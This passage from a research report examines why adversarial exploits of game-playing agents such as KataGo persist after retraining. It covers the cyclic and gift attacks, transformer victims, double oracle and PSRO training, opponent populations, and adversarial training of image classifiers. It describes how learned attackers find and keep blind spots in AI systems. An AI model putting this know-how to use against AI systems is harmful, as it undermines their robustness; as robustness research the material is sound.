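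The Go results differ on both counts, so they don't look like a cycle. The victims kept their defences against old adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues report that any adversary that could beat the victim it was trained against could also beat all earlier victims. They saw something similar in the KataGo networks that David Wu had patched by hand. The narrow cyclic adversary beat every network they tested of the type introduced in March 2023, until Wu added positions from that attack to the training.

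The victims' store of training games still held every earlier round, which probably prevented cycling. A victim with a smaller store might well forget what it learned in earlier rounds. So the Go results count against cycling as the explanation for this experiment, but other systems may still cycle.

### Too many versions of the same trap

In Wu's view, the cyclic attack covers a huge number of tactical situations, and an attacker needs only one or two that work. He lists some of the features that make one ring different from another:

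| Feature | Possibilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Eye in the ring | large (four points or more), small, or none | 3 |
| Style of the eye | dependent on the group linking up around the ring, or ordinary | 2 |
| Connections between the ring's stones | loose or solid | 2 |
| Group inside the ring | dead, unsettled or alive | 3 |
| What the ring has to do to survive | win a race for liberties against an outside group, make eyes, or both | 3 |

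Multiplying these gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 kinds of ring, not counting differences in liberties, which often decide who captures whom. If the ring, the group inside it and the group outside it could each have one to five liberties, there would be 108 × 125 = 13,500 kinds.

These counts are only illustrative. Some combinations are impossible because a ring with no eye has no eye style. Merging those cases reduces the count from 108 to 90. One defence can also cover many kinds, as it does for human players.

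The nine rounds took an average of about 600 GPU-days each, counting both attack and defence. If a network does have to learn each kind of ring separately, at one kind per round, 108 kinds would take about 65,000 GPU-days, roughly three times what KataGo's ordinary training had used by June 2022.

Ordinary Go also has a vast variety of capturing races between large groups, and Wu thinks self-play explores these reasonably well. But too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings, so it needs many examples of rings as well. An adversary then settles, more or less by chance, on one or two of the remaining flaws. Once it is winning, its training does little to push it towards others.

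This fits the nine-round experiment, and it explains why an adversary from outside the loop could find yet another version of the attack.

The retraining did generalise somewhat, however. The final victim, v9, mostly resisted the narrow cyclic adversary, which it had never faced in training. KataGo may also have learned something general from Wu's patches. When he first added ring positions to its training, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. Tseng and colleagues found that the narrow adversary's win rate fell faster when Wu later added positions from that attack. But by then KataGo had switched to a newer type of network and was training on a larger share of special positions, which may also explain the faster progress.

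### Is the network's design to blame?

Wu also had a theory about why rings in particular cause trouble. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, so information can cross the board only in many small steps. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

The network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a line of stones, the total would be complete at the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the total would keep going round and count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then appear to have eight or twelve, which would explain why KataGo rates a doomed ring as safe.

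Wu tested part of this idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error went away. He also found that three other convolutional Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, badly misjudged rings. He was more than 70% confident that the main cause was the design of these networks combined with a shortage of examples, but he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

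Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program with a vision transformer. This kind of network divides the board into small patches, and each patch can use information from every other patch within a single layer, so the network doesn't have to pass a count around the ring one step at a time. They trained their 16-layer network from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and somewhat above that level with 65,536.

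The transformer-based program had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also beat a small convolutional network that the team had trained in the same way for comparison, so the attack didn't rely on a quirk of transformers.

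The program was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and even with 512 visits it misjudged an 11-by-11 position that the researchers composed. If it failed because 16 layers are too few to judge a ring that stretches across a large board, it should have done much better on these smaller boards, where rings are shorter. The researchers allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

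The experiment gives less evidence about how hard the transformer was to attack. Including the original adversary's training, the attacker took 2,632 GPU-days to train, more than four times as many as its victim. The convolutional network used for comparison also became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust.

A hybrid design has given more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, with transformer blocks, which can compare distant parts of the board. ResTNet played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. It lost 24% of these games, while a purely convolutional network with the same number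 of blocks lost 70% from the same positions.

Both networks had trained on the same million games between strong human players, so the difference probably comes from the design. But the hybrid still lost about a quarter of its games against an old attack. Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The hybrid's mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the other network. A network that answered 0, meaning undecided, for every point would score about 1, so even the hybrid judged these positions poorly on average.

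Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the hybrid, so their result suggests only that a better design can learn more from the few rings in its training games.

### What self-play leaves out

The vision transformer and KataGo have different networks but learned in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because its games may not include the positions that expose a flaw.

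Large rings are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where he posts as lightvector, he adds that a ring often survives by chance even when the simple counting method gets it wrong, which leaves training with nothing to correct.

Training puts little pressure on an agent to correct a rare mistake. If the mistake comes up in a fraction p of training games and lowers the chance of winning by d when it does, correcting it raises the average win rate by p × d. If p is 0.001 and the mistake always turns a win into a loss, so that d is 1, the gain is a tenth of a percentage point. In self-play, d is likely to be much smaller, because the opponent also rates the ring as safe and seldom tries to capture it. An adversary that can steer every game into such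 a position raises both p and d to nearly 1, and the agent then loses almost every game because of a flaw that hardly affected its training.

Wu's first patch supports this account. It started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. Two months later, Wu reported that the network's evaluations of many of these positions had shifted dramatically. The network was still improving, though some kinds of ring were harder for it to learn than others.

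The vision transformer, a different network trained by self-play, developed two of the same weaknesses as KataGo. Its training left out the special starting positions that had corrected KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger opening. *Vision transformer*, a web page by the same researchers, describes a game in which the program went wrong in this opening and lost to the professional Ryan Li. The program won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. It also became vulnerable to rings early in its training, and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as more self-play made it stronger.

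However, a shortage of rings cannot be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the victim's games were against a cyclic adversary, so it encountered far more rings than it would in self-play. But each adversary mostly used its own version of the attack, so the victim trained on many rings of only a few kinds. This lack of variety matters only because the network generalises poorly, and poor generalisation would not matter if the network had trained on every kind.

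### A rule that almost never matters

The gift attack, in which KataGo fails to account for the superko rule forbidding its recapture, needs a separate explanation because it involves no ring. Wu found that the network's evaluations of such positions did not change when he changed which superko rule was in force, so the network apparently does not use its information about the rule in these positions.

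His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the one in the gift attack are also fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. The network has therefore trained on many examples in which the shape is safe and hardly any of the exception.

Unlike rings, which are rare altogether, this shape is common and only the exception is rare, so ordinary self-play may reinforce the mistake. Training on rings gives the network no examples that would correct it.

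The mistake also shows up after two or three moves, much sooner than with a ring, so more search easily fixes it.

Wu's patch stopped the gift adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained only one new adversary against the patched network, and they started its training from a cyclic adversary. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the gift attack has as many variants as the cyclic attack, or how many other rare exceptions KataGo has failed to learn.

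### Do larger observations give attackers more room?

Larger observations seem to help an attacker. The attack on Simple Push worked only once the players could send each other meaningless signals. When Czempin and Gleave varied the number of possible signals, the attack succeeded with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25.

The best policy would ignore the signals, since the two players are opponents and have no reason to help each other. But the victim has to learn to ignore each additional signal, and an attacker can look for signals that still affect the victim's behaviour.

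Factors other than the number of inputs also matter. In Simple Push, one player, the defender, knows which of two landmarks is the real target. The other, the aggressor, has to work it out by watching the defender. With 50 signals available, an attacker playing the defender got almost twice the normal return, while one playing the aggressor needed about 20 million timesteps of training just to reach the normal return. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the aggressor needs to watch its opponent's movements. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which players tag each other with beams of light, some victims resisted attack and others did not, although they all had the same kind of observation.

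Go also provides some weak evidence. Tseng and colleagues found that the gift adversary and the ninth adversary won with their usual attacks only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and the atari adversary only on boards of at least 15 by 15. A smaller board gives the attacker fewer points to control, but other differences could also explain the result. Small boards leave less room for a ring, KataGo plays almost perfectly on the smallest ones, and the adversaries had practiced on them much less because more than half of their training games were on the full-sized board.

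Retraining does not change the size of the observation, so size alone cannot explain why some exploits disappear and others survive. The size may affect how many different exploits exist, but even this connection may be loose, since Czempin and Gleave point out that some very simple games have complicated strategies, while some video games with huge observations have only a few sensible ones.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

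In Go, new exploits most plausibly survive retraining because self-play leaves out many situations and the network generalises too little from the ones it includes. The gift attack is probably another case of this, in which the network learned a rule without its exception. The evidence is against cycling and against convolution as the sole cause. It is less clear whether a wider variety of examples would be enough, or whether the network itself has to change.

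To test both possibilities, researchers could train several copies of a network on the same number of ring positions, with each copy's positions drawn from 5, 20 or 80 of the kinds that Wu's list implies. They would hold back some kinds for testing. If a lack of variety is the main problem, the copies trained on more kinds should make far fewer mistakes on the unfamiliar rings. If the network cannot generalise, each copy will handle the kinds it has seen and keep failing on the others.

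Repeating this with convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks would show whether some designs need fewer kinds. All three would have to learn by the same method, because in the published work the hybrid learned from human games and the transformer from self-play.

The test positions would cover only the kinds of ring someone had thought of, so the researchers would also have to train a fresh attacker against each network. They could then compare how much computation each attacker needed to win half its games at a fixed number of visits.

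To test for cycling, the researchers could run a different experiment, repeating the nine rounds with a store too small to keep games from the earlier rounds. If old adversaries began to win again, that would confirm that the stored games had prevented a cycle. If they kept losing, the victims must retain their defences for some other reason.

For the gift attack, researchers could train a network on pairs of positions that look the same but have different outcomes because of the superko rule. They could then check whether its evaluations also reflect the rule in shapes it was not trained on. If they reflect the rule only in shapes it was trained on, the network has probably memorised the exceptions without learning how the rule works.

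All this would take a lot of computing. Tseng and colleagues recommend a board of at least 13 by 13 for anyone without enough computing power to use the full-sized one, since their attacks mostly stop working on much smaller boards.

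## Can a wider range of opponents close the gap?

If exploits persist because the victim trains against too few kinds of attack, the obvious remedy is to train it against more kinds. One method from game theory adds opponents one at a time and is guaranteed to reach an unexploitable strategy in any finite two-player zero-sum game. But the guarantee requires perfect attackers, and the method can need an enormous number of opponents. Researchers have therefore built versions that use learned attackers and need less computation, and some have tested the resulting agents against new attackers.

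### Adding one best response at a time

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle method. Their example was a robot that has to cross a room while staying out of view of hidden sensors. An oracle here is a program that returns a best response to any given strategy, and the method uses one for each side. Each side starts with a list of one strategy, and the method then repeats these steps:

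1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists. The solution is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies, often random mixtures, that neither side can improve on by changing its own.
2. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, this time choosing from every strategy in the full game.
3. Add the best responses to the lists. If neither does better than the current mixtures, stop.

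In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock:

| Round | Strategies on the list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing gains | 0 |

In the second round, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so neither player has any reason to choose rock. Once scissors is added to the list, rock becomes useful again, and the answer is to play each move one third of the time. To prove this, let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays paper gains r − s on average, one who always plays scissors gains p − r, and one who always plays rock gains s − p. The three gains add up to zero, so at least one of these opponents comes out ahead unless all three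 gains are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3.

A rock-paper-scissors player who retrained only against the latest attack would give up rock after losing to paper, but would eventually return to it. The double oracle method avoids this cycle by keeping every strategy it has found.

The method always finishes, because each round either adds a new strategy to at least one list or stops, and a finite game has a limited number of strategies. When it stops, neither player can do better against the other's mixture with any strategy in the full game, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game too.

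The method worked well for the robot. With 328 possible sensor placements, it took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104 seconds. The solution was for the robot to choose randomly among several paths, because sensors could be placed to watch any single path it predictably took.

However, McMahan and colleagues assumed that the planner knows every place the opponent could put a sensor and what each sensor can see. The guarantee does not cover a sensor in a location the planner didn't know about. It also applies only to finite games. Go is finite, but an adversary who can push a robot with any force up to some limit has infinitely many possible attacks.

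### How many opponents might it take?

In the worst case, the method has to add every strategy in the game. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where it matters little because there are only three strategies. *Self-Play PSRO*, a 2022 paper on a later variant, notes that in many games the original method stops much earlier.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which it does not. In one, both players choose a number at the same time, and the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best strategy is to choose the highest number allowed.

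If both lists start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins two points and any larger number wins only one. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on. With numbers of 20 binary digits, the method needs about a million rounds to reach the largest number. The game can still be described briefly, because the players can choose their numbers one digit at a time.

Each new strategy in this game beats all the earlier ones, and the method discards none of them. Until the top number joins the list, though, a new attacker can still win two points every time, as it could at the start. In the nine-round Go experiment, victims similarly kept beating old attackers, while new attackers beat both the latest victim and its predecessors. An agent can therefore improve steadily against past attackers while remaining almost as exploitable as before, although the similarity doesn't show that Go has as long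 a sequence of strategies that each beat all the earlier ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a cleverer choice of mixture cannot avoid the problem if the choice depends only on how the strategies already on the list do against each other. For any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add all N.

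These games are built to be difficult. In practice, Zhang and Sandholm report, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong results, even in games too large to list in full. That may still require a lot of computation in a game like Go, where each round of attack and retraining took hundreds of GPU-days.

### When the best responses are learned

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go or StarCraft. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the oracles with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The strategies on the lists become whole policies, usually neural networks. PSRO plays the stored policies against each other to fill in a table of results, uses the table to compute a mixture for each side, and trains a new policy against the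 opponent's mixture. Training only against the newest opponent is the special case where the mixture gives that opponent all the weight.

With learned attackers, the stopping test is no longer reliable. Suppose that in the second round of rock-paper-scissors the learner never tries scissors. The best reply it can find to "always paper" is paper, which ties, so the method stops and reports an exploitability of 0 when the true figure is 1. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes the same problem in complex tasks, where learning a best response takes a lot of data and the result may still be poor.

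Leduc poker, which uses a deck of six cards, is small enough that Lanctot and colleagues could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent, the strongest possible new attacker, would gain against an agent. This measure, called exploitability, fell quickly at first for PSRO but then levelled off above zero. It fell more slowly at first for neural fictitious self-play, a rival method in which agents learn to play their own average past strategy, but ended up lower.

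PSRO did better, however, against a fixed set of poker programs. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its policies had learned to recognise and punish weak play, which made them somewhat less safe. A developer who judged the two methods by their results against those programs would have picked PSRO, even though it was more exploitable.

They also trained pairs of agents together in Laser Tag, then swapped in partners from separate but identical training runs. On three maps of increasing size, ordinary learners lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their combined reward after the swap. Agents from a parallel version of PSRO lost 6%, 8% and 15%.

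This is a large improvement against unfamiliar opponents, but those opponents were not trying to exploit the agents. Adding more levels of policies also soon made little difference. On the largest map, the loss was 25% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

Using only the top-level policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss from 6% to 15% on the first map and from 8% to 27% on the second, although it lowered the loss slightly on the third. A developer who trains against many opponents and then deploys a single network may therefore lose part of the benefit.

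### Choosing opponents more carefully

Ordinary PSRO can miss a less exploitable mix of the strategies it already has, as the second round of rock-paper-scissors shows. With only rock and paper on the list, it settles on "always paper", which has an exploitability of 1. A player who chose rock a third of the time and paper the rest would have an exploitability of 1/3. Against that player, scissors would win two thirds of the games and lose one third, for an average gain of 1/3, and paper would gain the same amount.

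Zhang, Yang and colleagues use this idea to measure a whole group of policies:

population exploitability of a group = the lowest exploitability of any mixture of its members

The Global PSRO method trains several candidate policies in each round. It estimates what the group's population exploitability would be after adding each candidate, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the attacker it trained to make that estimate, so each round adds two policies.

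In the reported experiments, Global PSRO reaches lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO in several two-player games, with the same amount of play and fewer opponents added. This is useful if each new opponent takes a lot of computation to train, but it does not remove the basic difficulty, because the selection depends on attackers that the method has to learn. If those attackers all miss the same weakness, the group that looks safest may not be. The proof that the method eventually reaches an equilibrium again assumes exact best responses.

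### Training against a large group

A simpler approach is to train the victim against many opponents at once, without calculating a mixture. Czempin and Gleave did this with up to 80 opponents. They then tested the finished victims with new attackers, which makes theirs one of the most informative experiments on this question. An intern's earlier attempt with five opponents had not made the runner in You Shall Not Pass more robust.

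The opponents had the same design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between two phases. All the opponents trained against the frozen victim, and then the victim trained against all of them. Each agent trained for 25 million timesteps. The experimenters then froze the victim and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million timesteps.

In Laser Tag, researchers trained victims against groups of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to start beating a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating one trained with 80 opponents. Larger groups generally helped more, though the results were noisy and each increase in group size helped less than the one before.

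The defence required far more training than the attack. With n opponents, total training is n + 1 times as long as the victim's own, so a group of 80 required just over 2 billion timesteps. The attacker needed fewer than 30 million. The 81-fold increase in the defender's training less than doubled the amount the attacker needed.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the hardened victims on average. But their results against the self-play victims got worse, so that by the end the self-play victims looked more robust than the hardened ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play victims was unstable. An attacker can keep its best version and discard later ones, so the early success is a better guide to how vulnerable the self-play victims were.

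In Simple Push, groups of 4, 8 and 16 opponents did not clearly protect victims better than a group of two. After 25 million timesteps, new adversaries did about as well as ordinary opponents against the hardened victims, though they had done far better than ordinary opponents against the self-play victims. After 50 million, they did slightly better than ordinary opponents against the hardened victims.

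Czempin and Gleave point out that Simple Push has only a handful of basic strategies, while Laser Tag allows many more variations, which may explain why the results differed. If the number of opponents needed depends on the number of distinct strategies, a small set could be enough even in an environment that looks complicated, as long as it has few sensible options. If the number grows with the number of possible situations, training would soon require too many opponents to be practical. Two small games cannot settle this, but the many versions of the cyclic attack are not encouraging for Go.

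The eighty opponents may also have learned similar ways to win, because they all had the same goal and different starting weights do not guarantee different strategies. Czempin and Gleave propose training fewer opponents and making them as different as possible. They think their defence might stop attackers with few resources or limited access to the victim, but probably not a nation-state.

### Groups of adversaries for robots

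Vinitsky and colleagues had already trained policies against a group of adversaries on control tasks in 2020. According to Czempin and Gleave, the group made the policies less likely to overfit to one adversary and left them less brittle than policies trained with random variations in their surroundings. The first experiments with robust adversarial reinforcement learning had left open whether a learned opponent is better than random disturbance, and this comparison addresses that question.

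The benefits of adding adversaries levelled off at fairly small group sizes. This may be because an adversary that disturbs a robot's surroundings has less room for different strategies than a second player does. But the adversaries also shared a fixed amount of training, so each one got less practice as the group grew. None of the test adversaries had trained against the finished policies.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, also train a robot against a group of adversaries, but concentrate on the most damaging ones. In each round, their method estimates the robot's return against every adversary and trains only the k adversaries that leave it with the lowest return. The robot then trains to raise its average return against the k adversaries that are worst for it.

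Suppose a robot's returns against five adversaries are 10, 50, 60, 90 and 100, and training tries to raise the average of the k lowest. With k = 1, it tries to raise only the 10, which may come from a situation too extreme to matter. With k = 5, it tries to raise the average of all five, which is 62, and may give the bad cases too little weight. With k = 3, it tries to raise the average of the lowest three, which is 40. Dong and colleagues report that their method produced more robust policies than rival methods on several simulated robots. That comparison ranks the training methods, but it doesn't measure how much training an outsider would need to find a new attack.

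Their paper also proves two results about how closely a group of adversaries can approximate the single worst one. The first concerns a fixed group whose members are all sufficiently different, with every possible adversary within a distance ε of some member. The group's worst member is then within ε of the true worst case.

The theorem in Dong and colleagues' paper gives a minimum number of adversaries, proportional to 1/ε. The number required could grow faster than that, although they conclude that it doesn't. Ten evenly spaced adversaries might cover the range if adversaries can differ in only one way, but if they can differ in ten independent ways, ten steps in each would require ten billion combinations.

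The second proof is about choosing adversaries at random. If each choice has a probability q of being close enough to the worst adversary, the chance that m choices all miss is (1 − q)^m. If q is one in a hundred, 299 choices give a 95% chance that at least one is close enough. If q is one in a million, the same chance requires about 3 million choices. The proof is therefore most useful when damaging strategies are common, but random opponents in You Shall Not Pass and sumo won less than 1% of their games.

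Dong and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of group is hard to construct in practice, and their method uses adversaries that learn instead. They prove that the ideal solution with a group of learning adversaries is the same as with one, so a group can only make that solution easier to find. Neither proof shows that a particular trained robot has no exploitable weakness.

### Can existing opponents replace a new attacker?

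A varied collection of opponents might make a good test, even if training against it is not enough. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) provide unusually direct evidence in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 43 programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions held in the early 2000s. Different programmers wrote most of the entries independently, so the collection is probably more varied than a group of networks that differ only in their starting weights.

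A match consists of 1,000 throws, and a program's score is its wins minus its losses. The programs can remember earlier throws, so winning depends mostly on predicting the opponent without becoming predictable. For each program, the researchers recorded the score of its most successful opponent among the 43. They then trained eight new attackers against that program and recorded the best score among the eight.

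The best existing opponent scored 316 on average and the best new attacker scored 420, so the existing collection revealed only about three quarters of the exploitability that the new attackers did. Against most of the programs, the existing opponents scored between half and all of what the new attackers scored. One program always threw rock, so any sensible attacker could take the maximum from it. The true gap may be larger, because the new attackers could see at most the last ten throws.

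The researchers also trained a network on games between 30 of the programs to predict their next throws. It was right 69% of the time for those programs and 56% of the time in games between the 13 left out of training. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. So what the network learned from varied opponents partly carried over to new ones.

The best learned agent in the study, PopRL, trained against the population. It won an average of 258 points per match and lost no more than about 11 to any program in the collection. But those programs were the kind of opponent PopRL had trained on, so the low figure doesn't show how much a new attacker could win. The repaired runner's results against its old adversary had the same limitation.

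The same caution applies to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which trained in a league that Czempin and Gleave describe as a large population of agents with diverse objectives. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists AlphaStar among the systems that reached professional level or better. A system can play that well and still be exploitable. KataGo was stronger than any human when adversaries were beating it almost every time. Success against the rest of the league would not show that AlphaStar is hard to exploit, since those agents were there to train it. The relevant test would be to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent from outside the league against it.

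DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, is designed to reach an equilibrium more directly. Its learning algorithm, R-NaD, uses self-play with adjusted rewards, which are meant to keep the players from endlessly cycling through strategies that counter each other. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues tried R-NaD on repeated rock-paper-scissors. It roughly broke even on average against the collection of opponents, but the opponent that did best against it won by between 20 and 40 points per match.

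Part of that loss is probably noise. No opponent can exploit a player who throws at random, yet the same test gave such a player a worst loss of about 9 points, because the worst loss is the largest of many noisy results. R-NaD was therefore hard for these opponents to exploit. But this is evidence about the algorithm in a small game, not about DeepNash in Stratego, and the opponents again came from the existing collection.

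### Searching for different kinds of weakness

Once a learned adversary finds an exploit that wins, its training does little to push it towards a second. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that forces the adversary to search more widely, and applies it to TiZero, an agent that controls a team in a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks for a bad situation for TiZero with the ball in each one. It compares TiZero with several reference policies, and for each combination of area and reference policy it stores the worst situation found so far. It works as follows:

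1. Take a stored situation and change it slightly, for example by moving the ball or some of the players.
2. Let TiZero play on from there, and let the reference policy do the same.
3. Calculate the regret, which is how much better the reference policy did.
4. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for the same area and reference policy, replace the stored one.

Using regret avoids filling the collection with hopeless positions, because a situation counts against TiZero only if another policy could have handled it better. Huang and colleagues used an oracle for a similar reason when they trained a merging car. In some of the situations MADRID found, TiZero gets caught offside.

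MADRID finds weaknesses in TiZero without retraining it, but its results could help with repairs. David Wu had to write KataGo's training positions by hand after studying each exploit, and a search like this might supply a wider variety automatically. However, the designer decides which differences between situations matter. Dividing football situations by the position of the ball makes sense, but a similar search in Go that sorted positions by the location of a ring would not have been directed toward the gift attack. MADRID also starts play from the situations it finds, while a real opponent would first have to steer the game there.

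The same thesis presents MAESTRO, which does train agents. It chooses opponents and surroundings together, because an opponent that is harmless on one map may be dangerous on another. Samvelyan tested the trained agents in Laser Tag and a car-racing game against agents from other training methods and against specialists trained on a particular map or track. These are good tests of general ability, but the specialists were not trained to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

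### Changing the victim instead of its opponents

Latent adversarial training is meant to prepare a network for attacks that its developers haven't found. A network computes its output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. During training, an adversary changes these activations directly, within some limit, and the network learns to behave well anyway. If many attacks work by producing the same mistaken activations, training the network to handle those activations might protect it against all of them.

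The cyclic attack shows why this approach is attractive. Its many versions look different on the board but may all lead KataGo's network to represent a doomed group as safe. An adversary that could create this internal error directly would not need to find every version. The limit on these internal changes is hard to choose, as it was with the forces on Pinto and colleagues' robots. Training may leave out the states that real attacks produce if the limit is too low, and it will include states that no real situation could cause if the limit is too high. Testing the network against these artificial changes would still be testing it against its training adversary, so the finished network would also need to be tested against a new attacker that can only make legal moves.

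A victim could also keep adapting while in use, as Gleave hoped when he compared a frozen policy to a chess player with no memory. The top rock-paper-scissors programs adapt within a match. One of them, Iocaine Powder, predicts the opponent's next throw in several ways, works out replies to each prediction, and uses whichever approach would have done best so far. Greenberg, which extends this idea, won 288 points per match on average and lost by no more than about 4 points to any program in the collection.

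These programs have up to 1,000 throws to detect a problem, and losing a single throw matters very little. KataGo often detected a cyclic attack only one move before it lost the ring, too late to adapt within that game.

An attacker that knows the victim's rule for adapting can also prepare for that adaptation. A program that learns within a match but starts each match in the same state is in effect a fixed policy with a memory. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained their new attackers against such programs by playing complete matches repeatedly. A victim that carries its learning from one match to the next is a harder target, but the attacker can then play misleadingly to teach it a bad habit. A fair test would have to let the attacker both prepare for the victim's adaptation and try to mislead it.

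## Do image classifiers and language-model agents show the same pattern?

The nine-round Go result might be specific to Go, where one trap has a huge number of versions. Image classifiers and language-model agents are useful comparisons because developers also harden them by training them on attacks. In both fields, retraining protects well against the attacks used in training but much less well against others. But one 2026 defence for language-model agents has held up fairly well against new attackers.

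### Training on worst-case pixel changes

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make it output the wrong label. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for the worst of these changes. Let x be a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the pixels, and h a network with weights θ. The loss is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Training looks for the weights that achieve

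min over θ of the average of [ max over δ no larger than ε of loss(h(x + δ), y) ]

This is the minimax objective again, with the attacker choosing δ and the defender choosing θ. In a common version, the budget ε limits each pixel's change to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

An attack on a classifier takes little computing to produce because it is a single altered picture, while an attack on a Go program takes a game of several hundred moves. Researchers can therefore compute new attacks against the current network at every training step, whereas the Go victims faced one frozen adversary for a whole round.

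Within the budget, this gives real but incomplete protection. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a leaderboard of defended classifiers. The leaderboard appears to be for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The top entry, from 2023, labels 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07% under attack. An attacker who stays within the budget can make the network mislabel about a quarter of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The copy seems to date from 2024, and the record has probably risen since. But *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes this problem as largely unsolved after a decade of research.

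### Retraining as new attacks appear

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested what happens when the attacker changes a picture in some other way, using four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. One limits the total change across all the pixels, and another limits the change to each pixel. A spatial attack shifts parts of the picture slightly, and a colour attack alters its colours.

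They trained a classifier on the total-change attack, then retrained it on each of the other attacks in turn, using only the newest one each time. The table shows the percentage of pictures it labelled correctly under each attack.

| Latest training | Total change | Spatial | Per pixel | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Spatial | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
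| Per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Colour | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

The first classifier got only 2.1% right under the spatial attack, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten categories. Retraining on the spatial attack raised the figure to 54.5% but weakened the defence against the total-change attack. It also cut accuracy under the per-pixel attack, which the classifier had not yet trained on, from 28.4% to 6.1%. By the end, the classifier was almost as vulnerable to the spatial attack as it had been at the start.

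This resembles the cycling that the Go victims seem to have avoided by keeping their old games. Mixing earlier attacks into the retraining also helped Dai and colleagues' final classifier, which got 44.8% of the pictures right under the spatial attack. It withstood all four attacks on 29.4% of the pictures, compared with 2.5% for the classifier retrained only on the newest attack.

They also added a penalty for letting an attack move the network's output scores far from their values on the unaltered picture. Their reasoning starts from a bound on the gap between the network's average losses under two attacks:

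gap ≤ M × (r₁ + r₂) + D

r₁ and r₂ are the furthest each attack can move the scores, averaged over the pictures. M depends on how sharply the loss responds to the scores, and D is a statistical correction that shrinks with more pictures. If both attacks can move the scores only a little, a network that resists one should resist the other almost as well. But training can directly reduce only the r of an attack the developers already have. If M is 1, r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 3, cutting r₁ to 0.1 lowers the bound only from 3.5 to 3.1, ignoring D. The bound therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that the penalty will help against an unknown attack.

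The penalty helped a great deal in one case. A classifier trained on the total-change attack with the penalty got 48.2% right under the spatial attack instead of 2.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than two percentage points. Retraining can evidently protect against an attack that wasn't used in training.

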